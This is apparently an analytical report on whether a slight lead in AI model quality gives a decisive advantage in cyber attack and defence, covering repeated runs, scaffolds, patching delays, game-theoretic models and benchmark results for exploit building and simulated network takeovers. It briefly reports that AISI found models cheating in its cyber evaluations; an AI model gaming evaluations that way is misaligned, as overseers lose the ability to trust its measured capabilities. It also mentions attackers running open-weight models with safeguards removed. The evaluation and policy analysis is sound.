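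Where these assumptions hold, a better model only reduces the cost of getting a result, and a weaker model is still cheaper overall if it costs less than a fifth as much per try. Price differences between models can be much larger. Fort estimates that GPT-5.4-nano costs about a hundredth as much per token as Mythos Preview, although he had to guess the price of Mythos. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* describes an experiment in which the security researcher LiveOverflow found that small models could discover the same zero-days as large ones if he ran them several times. He did not measure how many false alarms they raised.

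The formula depends on how an average success rate of 2% is spread across flaws. Imagine a program with 100 flaws and a model that finds two of them in one search. If each search has a 2% chance of finding each flaw, five searches will find about ten flaws and 200 will find nearly all of them. But if the model always finds the same two flaws and can't find the other 98, more searches won't help. A benchmark that allowed one try per flaw would give the same score in both cases. The data on real models suggest a mixture. In AISLE's scanner, small models found the FreeBSD flaw in some runs and missed it in others, so more runs would help. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on the OpenBSD function in all eight runs, and there is no sign that more runs would have helped.

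Repetition also requires an easy way to tell success from failure. An attacker can test an exploit by running it on a copy of the target, but someone has to check each suspected flaw. If a model raised false alarms on two-thirds of FreeBSD's 35,000 kernel files, as the six models did on the repaired function, there would be over 23,000 reports to check. More searches with the same model would add to that number. AISLE's scanner reduced it to hundreds, which is why Fort considers the system around the model so important.

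### More tokens and better scaffolds

A model can spend longer on one attempt instead of starting again. When Lyptus Research let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex use five times as many tokens, the length of task the model could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

That increase is about as large as the benefit of a slight lead. If five points on Epoch AI's index still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, multiplying the horizon by 3.4 equals a gain of nearly nine points, or seven to eight months of progress. This comparison is rough because the conversion comes from METR's tasks, but it suggests that a government eight points behind could catch up by spending five times as much on each attempt, if its rival did not do the same. It also means that when two governments have the same model but only one spends this much, the gap between them can be as large as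 if that government's model were months ahead.

The choice of scaffold can affect results about as much as the choice of model. In its August comparison, Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three different scaffolds, and the share of known flaws it found varied by a factor of 6.5. Semgrep concludes that the scaffold mattered more than the model, but the margin is small. In the standard-prompt runs, the best model found 5.7 times as many flaws as the worst. Semgrep sells a scaffold that it included in the comparison, and it acknowledges this interest.

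However, Semgrep's conclusion is stronger for slight leads than those two numbers suggest. The 5.7-fold difference is between Claude Opus 5, at $22.23 a run, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 17 cents. Close rivals differed much less. Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws and GPT-5.6 Luna found 34.5%. A change of scaffold could easily reverse the order of two models that close.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the scaffold makes such a difference. Cloudflare, which runs and protects a large part of the web, had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to search more than fifty of its own code repositories. In earlier work with AI models, it had first asked an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities. The agent produced findings but covered very little of the code. Cloudflare estimates that one session usefully examines perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before the model's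 working memory fills up. An agent also tends to follow one idea at a time, while a thorough search has to test thousands of narrow ones.

Cloudflare's scaffold therefore divides up the work. One agent reads the repository, maps its parts and lists the tasks. About fifty others then work in parallel, each looking for one type of attack in one area, with tools to run test code. A separate agent with different instructions tries to disprove every finding. Later stages go back to areas that got little attention, merge duplicates, and check whether an outsider could reach the flaw. Cloudflare considers this last check the most important, since a flaw no attacker can reach is harmless.

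Cloudflare also ran other leading models in the same scaffold. They found many of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned about them better than the company expected. But they tended to stop after describing a bug, without working out whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit and test it. So the scaffold made up for much of the difference in finding bugs, but less of the difference in exploiting them. Cloudflare gives no counts for this comparison, and it sells the kind of defences its article recommends.

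The leader can use a scaffold too. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to improve its scaffold, which suggests that a better model may help its owner build better tools around it. But good scaffolds also spread, since AISLE published its scanner's code and Cloudflare publicly described its scaffold's design. A government that is behind on models can copy a design much faster than it can train a new model.

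### Where substitution works and where it fails

More tries and better tools help most in finding common types of flaw in code the searcher can read. The weaker model has some chance of finding each flaw, a failed attempt costs only money, and the target doesn't notice it. If a rival needed five times as many attempts as Anthropic did on OpenBSD, at the same price, it would pay under $100,000, which is a small amount for a government. A lead that saves that much is useful but won't decide a conflict.

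Extra runs can't make up for a weaker model when that model has no realistic chance of success. According to Axios, no AI model had completed AISI's 32-step attack before Mythos Preview. If a model canntake one of the necessary steps, extra runs don't help unless the scaffold or a human expert supplies that step. But GPT-5.5 later completed the attack in two of ten runs. If that is its true success rate, two attempts would give it a 36% chance of succeeding at least once, more than Mythos Preview's 30% chance in one attempt. A slight lead therefore matters most during the months when one side's model can do something that the other's can't do at all.

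A government attacking a live target can't treat 114 attempts with a 2% chance of success each as equal to 22 with a 10% chance, because one failure can alert the defender. If it can get the same software the target uses, it can do much of its searching and testing on copies beforehand. If it can't, as with a rival's custom-built military systems, reliability on the first attempt matters far more, and spending more money is a poor substitute for having a better model.

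## The case that a lead is worth only the repair time it buys

On the third view, a better model gives its holder a head start, worth whatever the holder gets done before the rival catches up. Suppose a defender gets a model five months before attackers have anything as good. A browser maker that can write and deliver a fix within a month will have fixed any flaws the model finds in the first four months. A hospital that takes eight months to install a fix gains nothing, because attackers will have a comparable model three months before the first fix is in place. The hospital may even be worse off, because attackers can study the fix before the hospital installs it.

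The defender's repair speed also affects the value of a lead when the attacker holds it. An attacker with the better model can use the flaws it finds until the defender has a similar model and has repaired what that model finds. If the defender repairs slowly, the attacker's advantage outlasts its lead in models.

### Giving defenders the better model first

Anthropic and OpenAI use this reasoning to justify restricting their strongest security models. Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* describes Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, as an effort to secure critical software with the help of companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco. When one of these companies fixes a flaw in its own product, the fix protects every customer who installs it, so a small number of partners can protect a very large number of computers.

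OpenAI argued in April against limiting such models to a few approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). It proposed to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt, giving more access to the users it trusts more. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, added that attackers don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm. If she is right, holding back the best model gives only partial protection, and defenders also have to repair the flaws that ordinary models can find.

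By August OpenAI was calling the period before attackers catch up the "defender's window". Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote a blog post titled *The Defender's Window*. The phrase also appears in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that more than 100 companies and organisations signed. The letter predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months.

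Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself puts open-weight models only a few months behind the best ones, so defenders have little time. Restricting a model delays attackers but doesn't stop them, so the policy works only if defenders use the delay.

### Who can use a head start

A head start helps only defenders who have the model and enough people to act on its findings. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that AI helps defenders but doubts that schools, hospitals, small companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source software will benefit as much as large companies.

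Leading models have also often refused defenders' requests, which led OpenAI to offer vetted defenders a more permissive version, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some researchers still object to the limits on Daybreak Blue, the general-defence tier of OpenAI's programme. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, they say the limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A defender without access to the restricted models can run the same open-weight model as the attacker, but then has no head start.

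In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI addresses the problem of access by offering its models to the security firms that already protect other organisations. It has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources. But Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) points out that the subsidy provides access to tools, not money. A water company with no security staff would still need someone to check the findings and install the fixes.

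In Global Security Mag's *100+ companies call for collective AI cyber defense actions*, John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, makes a similar complaint about the open letter. He says many of the organisations it addresses are understaffed and underfunded, and that the signatories could give them free services instead of advice. Two other critics point to conflicts of interest. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock notes that the companies asking governments to fund AI defences would be paid to supply them. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs adds that some signatories are shortening the window themselves by building stronger models. All three work for firms that sell security services.

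Even with expert help, repair lags behind discovery. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, which looks for flaws in open-source software and helps fix them. Exame reports that by 25 October 2026 the programme had 1,995 findings in 68 projects. Its engineers had written 679 fixes, and the projects had accepted 466, equal to 23% of the number of findings. Some findings may turn out not to be serious, and users still have to install the accepted fixes.

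Maintainers have good reason to check each fix before accepting it. When Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that projects had already adopted, it found that 21 had broken something, although by its account none had weakened a security protection. A better model would find more flaws, but it would speed up repairs only if it also helped maintainers check the fixes.

### Organisations that patch late

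*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ few security staff and install fixes slowly. Such organisations are common. In a British government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

The first example is WannaCry, a malicious program that locked files and demanded payment. In 2017 it hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The US National Security Agency had known about the underlying flaw in Windows for years, and told Microsoft only after hackers leaked the agency's exploit. Microsoft released a fix two months before WannaCry began to spread, so the victims were users who had not installed it.

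The second example is Equifax, an American credit agency. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in software it used. Its staff began installing the fix at once but missed one old application, and attackers got in through it two months later. Equifax took another 76 days to notice them, and lost records on about 148 million Americans. An earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not acted on it.

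In both cases the fix already existed, so a better model for finding flaws would not have helped. Murphy and Stone argue that writing fixes rarely delays defenders. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for zero-days, says 96.9% of the flaws it reported had a fix before its disclosure deadline, normally 90 days. AI could help more with later steps, for example by keeping an up-to-date list of every machine and the software on it. Such a list might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. But every company's systems are different, so each would have to adapt the tool to its own.

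Many of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making attacks cheaper. A 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program for managing printers, fits their prediction. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* that an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently published flaws, first broke in after less than four hours, and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Even a company that installs updates within two weeks would be too slow to stop such a campaign.

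A slight lead therefore matters least against organisations like these, which remain exposed even to attackers with older models until they install the fixes.

### How faster repair can make up for a worse model

Three papers from 2026 describe the race between attack and repair mathematically. None fits its numbers to data on the quality of AI models, so they can show how the parts of the race interact but can't predict who will win.

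*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) begins by bounding the time a defender needs to clear a fixed set of *N* flaws. It assumes that the defender has at least a probability ε of finding any given remaining flaw in each round of testing, and that every fix works and lasts. The chance that any flaw remains after *t* rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 100 flaws, the defender needs at most about 380 rounds to be 95% sure of having fixed them all if ε is 2%, and about 190 if ε is 4%.

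A model that is twice as likely to find each flaw halves the time needed to find them. But extra time doesn't help with flaws that the defender's model can't find at all, and the argument for compounding depends on those flaws. Developers also keep adding code, so the set of flaws changes.

The paper then uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on ending break-ins. The attacker sees this and chooses how hard to search. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, but the same equations can describe a race to find a flaw in ordinary software.

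| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | The attacker's search effort | Chosen by the attacker |
| *r* | Rate at which one unit of effort finds the flaw | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of one unit of effort | 1 |
| *v* | Attacker's gain per unit of time that the exploit works | 4 |
| *m* | Rate at which the defender finds and removes the flaw before a break-in | 1, before extra spending |
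| *μ* | Rate at which the defender ends a break-in | 1, before extra spending |

If the unit of time is a month, a rate of 2 means that the event takes half a month on average. The attacker finds the flaw at rate *ra* and the defender removes it at rate *m*, so the attacker gets there first with probability

p = ra / (ra + m)

A break-in lasts 1/μ on average and earns the attacker *v* per unit of time. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

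U = (v/μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca

When *a* is very small, *p* is close to ra/m, so the first bit of effort earns about vr/(mμ) per unit and costs *c*. Further effort earns less and less. If even the first bit doesn't pay, the attacker does best not to search at all, which happens when

mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c

The threshold θ combines what the attacker stands to gain, how productive its search is, and what the search costs. In the example, θ is 4, which a defender can reach with *m* and *μ* both at 2, or with *m* at 1 and *μ* at 4. A defender that finds flaws half as fast can therefore still deter the attacker if it ends break-ins twice as fast.

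A better AI model would plausibly raise *r* for an attacker and *m* for a defender, though Majumdar and Chavan don't discuss the quality of either side's model. When *mμ* is below the threshold, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμ/θ), which gives the following results.

| Case | *r* | *m* | *μ* | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender deters the attacker | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Attacker's search becomes 20% more productive | 1.2 | 2 | 2 | 9% |
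| Attacker's search becomes twice as productive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 29% |
| Defender responds by ending break-ins twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0% |
| Defender responds by finding flaws twice as fast | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0% |

A small lead has a modest effect here. If the attacker's search becomes 20% more productive, the defender can restore deterrence by ending break-ins 20% faster.

Faster repair also helps when the defender can't deter the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, attacks are cheap, with θ at 16. A defender with *m* at 2.78 and *μ* at 1 suffers a break-in 58% of the time, and so does one with *m* at 1.21 and *μ* at 2.30. But the second defender's break-ins last less than half as long, even though it finds flaws less than half as fast.

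The rate *m* covers removing a flaw as well as finding it, so an organisation with an excellent model but slow patching has a low *m*. The other rate, *μ*, matters only if the attacker gains more the longer the break-in lasts. If an attacker copies every file it wants within an hour, ending the break-in the next day does not reduce its gain. The threshold for deterrence also rises with the attacker's stakes. A government at war might value access to a power grid a hundred times more than a criminal would, and *mμ* would then have to be a hundred times higher to deter it.

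### When equal gains don't cancel

*The dual-use gap* claims that the gains do not cancel when AI improves attackers and defenders by the same factor. In Majumdar and Chavan's game they can cancel, as the last row of the table shows, but that row assumes that the defender also gets the better model. If an organisation doesn't have access to it, only the attacker improves, and the chance of a break-in rises from zero to 29%.

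Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which equal gains for attackers and defender do not cancel out. In their model, new flaws keep appearing, and the defender discovers each one after a random delay. Discovered flaws join a queue and the defender fixes them one at a time. Each unfixed flaw draws attackers, and every active attacker attracts more. Each attacker eventually exploits the flaw once and leaves.

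The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which the defender discovers a flaw and the defender's spare patching capacity. Spare capacity is the rate at which the defender can fix flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear. In their example, the researchers compare a baseline with a case in which AI doubles the abilities of both sides.

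| | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of attackers (attraction minus departure) | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Defender's discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

After the doubling, the defender patches quickly enough but discovers flaws too slowly. The average is unbounded because rare flaws stay undiscovered for a long time while the number of attackers keeps growing, not because attackers exploit every flaw endlessly.

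The result depends heavily on which rates AI is assumed to change. The researchers double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave, so the growth rate rises almost fourfold while discovery only doubles. If every rate in the model doubled, including the rate at which new flaws appear, everything would happen twice as fast and the average would still be 34. In a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, the average is always finite.

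A slight lead could have a large effect on a defender who is close to the boundary and barely keeping up, as the first view predicts. With attackers still doubled, the paper's formula gives an average of about 22 exploits if the defender improves by a factor of 2.3 instead of 2. But that defender might not need a better model. Cosandal and colleagues show that when discovery and patching draw on one fixed budget of speed, the defender does best when its discovery rate equals its spare patching capacity. A defender with a long queue of known flaws should put more into patching before speeding up discovery.

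### Attackers who adapt

Attackers also study the defences they face. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this by giving an attacker's AI two effects. It makes attacks stronger, and it makes the defender's existing AI tools less effective. If the defender is good at detecting intrusions, for example, the attacker invests in avoiding detection. In a simplified form of his equation, with an even chance of a break-in before either side uses AI, the probability becomes

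q = h / (h + 1 + D)

where *h* is the strength of the attack, starting at 1, and *D* is how much the defender's AI tools contribute.

Suppose *h* stays at 1 and the attacker learns to halve the effect of the defender's tools (these numbers are invented). The chance of a break-in rises from 20% to 29% against a strong defence (*D* = 3), and from 33% to 40% against a weak one (*D* = 1). The strong defence is still better, but the attacker gains more by adapting to it. A defender's head start can therefore lose value before the attacker has an equally good model.

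Repairing a flaw should give longer-lasting protection than detecting an attack, because an attacker can't adapt to exploit a flaw that no longer exists. Bono agrees that defenders can reduce the problem by attacking their own systems and fixing the flaws they find, but thinks they can't eliminate it. Defenders have to make each change without disrupting systems that people are using, while attackers can adapt immediately.

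He sees more promise in sharing warnings, so that signs of an attack on one system help to detect attacks on others. Suppose a defender has *N* systems and a fixed capacity for analysing warnings, which it has to divide among them. Before either side has invested in AI, the effect of one more unit of attack relative to one more unit of defence is proportional to

N / (1 + g(N − 1))

where *g* runs from 0, when warnings from one system say nothing about the others, to 1, when they are equally useful everywhere. With ten systems, the value falls from 10 without sharing to about 1.8 when *g* is 0.5, and to 1 with full sharing. By comparison, an AI model that made each unit of attack 20% more effective would raise the ratio by only 20%. In this model, a defender with many systems can gain more from sharing warnings than it would lose from a slight lead on the attacker's side.

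The formula covers a single defender's systems. Bono argues, without deriving it, that separate organisations will share too little, because each bears the burden of sharing while others get most of the benefit. Restricted release makes this problem more important, because organisations outside Project Glasswing don't have the model and depend on the fixes and warnings its members pass on. Anthropic has said it will share what it learns from the programme with the rest of the industry.

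## How steeply do results rise with model quality?

How much a slight lead in model quality changes results depends on the task. In 2026, researchers ran separate tests of how well models find flaws, build exploits and attack whole networks. A model can be far ahead of another at one of these tasks and equal to it at another.

### Building exploits

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly because of its ability to build exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Opus 4.6 had found flaws, since fixed, in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then repeated the experiment as a formal benchmark of 250 attempts. Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 181 of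 them and gained partial control in another 29.

The test environment left out the browser's outer defences, including the sandbox that confines an attacker's code. An exploit that worked there would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used a harder target. It tested models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and Edge, with all of V8's own defences on. Each model received the flawed version and the fix, so it did not have to find the flaw itself. It then had 300 turns to get as far as it could towards running code of its own choosing. The table counts the flaws on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three runs. Anthropic ran its own models and sent the transcripts to the ExploitBench researchers for checking, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng,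 Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage reached, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 13 |
| Gains limited control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Gets out of V8's sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview triggered 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5, gained limited control on 2.7 times as many, and escaped the sandbox on ten times as many. More turns would probably not have closed the gap, because the weaker models often stalled before using all their turns. However, runs with Mythos Preview cost four times as much on average ($204 against $51), partly because of its higher price per token.

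Lee and Brumley also sent the models prompts during the run, such as a reminder of how many turns remained. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. In OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.5 reached the final stage on one flaw. A better scaffold therefore closed part of the gap in the middle of the task but almost none at the end.

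### How large was Mythos Preview's lead?

Mythos Preview's lead must have been slight for these results to show that a slight lead has a large effect. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests, most of them about building exploits, into an index called the Cyber ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

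By that measure, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by about four months of progress, which is well within the range of a slight lead. It built 18 complete exploits, while GPT-5.5 built none. However, the index includes ExploitBench, so a large gap on ExploitBench also increases the measured lead, and the interval around that estimate is wide.

The lead over Opus 4.6 was probably longer. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line when it came out in February, Mythos Preview was about nine months of progress ahead of it, because it came out two months later and was seven months above the trend. The Firefox result, 181 exploits against two, is therefore weak evidence about slight leads.

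The same applies to ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and many smaller programs. Four research institutions built it, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws within the two-hour limit and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Counting exploits that used a different flaw in the same program raises the totals to 226 and 36, which lowers the ratio from about ten to about six. An attacker would usually accept any flaw that worked. Some of the target's defences were off in these runs, and the benchmark's creators estimate, according to Epoch AI, that only 60% to 70% of the flaws permit a full exploit even with those defences off.

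A third test measures how much money a model can take from 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The model has to find the flaw in each contract as well as exploit it. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next model. They attribute the gap mainly to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. With so few contracts, one valuable target can change the ranking, so the result is weak evidence of how steeply takings rise with model quality in general.

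### Pass marks and saturated tests

Part of the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 comes from what counts as success. ExploitBench breaks the work into 16 capabilities. On the public leaderboard in May, which The Decoder reported, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of them and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, less than a twofold difference. But Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. (The leaderboard includes more kinds of run than the table above, so its totals are higher.)

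A complete exploit needs every stage to work, so the differences between models at each stage multiply. In Lee and Brumley's results, Mythos Preview triggered 90% of the flaws, against 66% for GPT-5.5. It gained limited control on 95% of the flaws it had triggered, against 48% for GPT-5.5, and then got out of the sandbox on 60% of those, against 15%. Multiplying these rates gives complete exploits for 51% of the flaws with Mythos Preview and 5% with GPT-5.5. If a model improves steadily at every stage, its rate of complete exploits will stay close to zero for a long time and then rise quickly, which will look like a jump to anyone who measures only complete exploits.

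The jump is real for an attacker, because an incomplete exploit is useless. But a score of zero does not mean a rival is far behind. In Anthropic's June figures, as reported by Vellum, GPT-5.5 scored 34% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 69%. By September, OpenAI was reporting 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, both without their usual safeguards. The two companies ran these tests separately, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but OpenAI had clearly been months, not years, away from Mythos Preview's level.

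A test that both models nearly complete has the opposite fault and hides the gap between them. In terms of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the logistic curve behind Epoch AI's index becomes

p / (1 − p) = e^(a(C − d))

A lead of Δ points therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^(aΔ), however hard the test is. The next table shows how the success rate changes when a lead doubles the odds and when it multiplies them by 20.

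| Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model, odds doubled | Stronger model, odds × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

If the weaker model already succeeds 90% of the time, a small test can't tell the two leads apart.

Epoch AI thinks people disagreed about Mythos Preview in the spring partly because scores on many of the tests that first compared it with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum. On AISI's hardest short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reports that the difference between the top two was within the margin of error. AISI's suite also has six tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six, and GPT-5.5 did so on five.

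The other reason is that some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at security work. Anthropic gave defenders a much stronger version.

### Attacks on a whole network

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first tests on AISI's simulated company network, which has about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The difference is less than 40%, but Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of its ten runs and Opus 4.6 never finished it.

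Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three runs it finished. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6 managed. So the two models got about equally far in most runs, and most of Mythos Preview's lead in the average came from the three runs it finished. A few hard steps seem to stop most runs, and a model that gets past them seems to have a good chance of finishing. This differs from the chain calculation, in which every step is equally likely to fail.

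Ten runs per model are too few to measure such a gap well. If the two models were equally good and three of the 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about 10% of the time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten runs. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The same article reports that GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten runs, one more than AISI first reported. The gap between six and three is weaker evidence of a real difference, because two equally good models would produce a result at least that favourable to Mythos Preview nearly one time in five.

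The newer version also finished a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten runs. No model had finished it before. The two versions share a name and came out weeks apart, so ranking models by name can hide differences as large as those between competing models.

The token budget also affects how steeply results appear to rise with model quality. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Recent models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. Extra spending may therefore help a rival with an older model less than the earlier examples of substitution suggest, at least on long attacks.

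None of these runs had a defender watching for intruders. The simulations begin after the attacker has got into the network, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Active defenders might widen the gap between two models by stopping only the one that makes more mistakes, or remove it by stopping both. In July AISI also reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber evaluations, so completing a task doesn't always prove that a model has the skill the task was meant to test.

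### Finding flaws

Carlini and colleagues also ran an experiment that covers both finding flaws and exploiting them. They gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts outside input) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst failure the model could cause, from a simple crash at level one to full control of the program at level five. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 failures at the two lowest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the highest level ten times, and Opus 4.6 never reached it.

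Causing a simple crash mainly requires finding a flaw, and the better model, Mythos Preview, did a little more than twice as well at this. Taking full control also requires an exploit, and only Mythos Preview achieved it. If Mythos Preview was about nine months of progress ahead, a slight lead would presumably increase the number of crashes by less. On a later version of this test, which Epoch AI cites, Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Opus 4.8 61.5%.

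Outside the laboratory, the number of discovered flaws rose sharply when defenders got Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were also searching much more than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that nobody knows how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

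Reports from individual companies have the same weakness. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 flaws when it normally finds five to ten a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. It used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the increase doesn't show how much either company's models contributed. About 30% of the reported flaws were false alarms.

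Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's real advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real, so skill at exploitation would also help defenders by saving their experts' time. However, Axios reports that XBOW, a company that uses AI to test security, found Mythos Preview extremely good at examining source code but less impressive at validating exploits.

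The security company Hacktron ran eight models in the same scaffold on Fider, a small web application for collecting users' suggestions. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, reports how many of 15 known flaws each model found. Fider's developers had published the fixes after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned the answers from them.

| Model | Flaws found, of 15 | Critical or high-severity flaws found, of 7 |
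|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 (open-weight) | 6 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | 3 | 2 |

Results here are only loosely related to model quality. Opus 4.8 found about half as many flaws as Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model from the same developer. Hacktron doesn't know why, but suspects that safeguards interfered or that Opus 4.8 identified real flaws and then wrongly rejected them. GPT-5.5 found 11 flaws when run in Hacktron's scaffold and 7 when run in OpenAI's, a difference as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in the same scaffold.

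The sample is so small that a difference of two or three flaws could be chance. Hacktron also sells the scaffold that did well. One result that favours the better models does not show in the averages. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found a critical flaw that let an outsider take over accounts without logging in. An attacker with either model would have had a way in that a defender using any of the other six would have missed.

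A more basic problem with tests like this one is that they don't count any new flaws a model finds, which are the kind that would give its owner an advantage. Hacktron's list included only flaws that another company's AI scanner had already found.

### Results from the newest models

The models of late 2026 make it possible to compare known leads with security results. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores for three of the company's models on two tests, CVE Rediscovery and CyScenarioBench. Judging by its name, CVE Rediscovery tests whether a model can find publicly recorded flaws again. CyScenarioBench, developed by the security company Irregular, consists of complete attack tasks and gives no credit for partial success. For Mythos 5.2 and 5.1, the table uses the general index scores of Fable 5.2 and 5.1, the versions with safeguards against misuse.

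| | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (ECI) | 174 | 169 | about 166 |
| CVE Rediscovery | 89.6% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| CyScenarioBench | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% |

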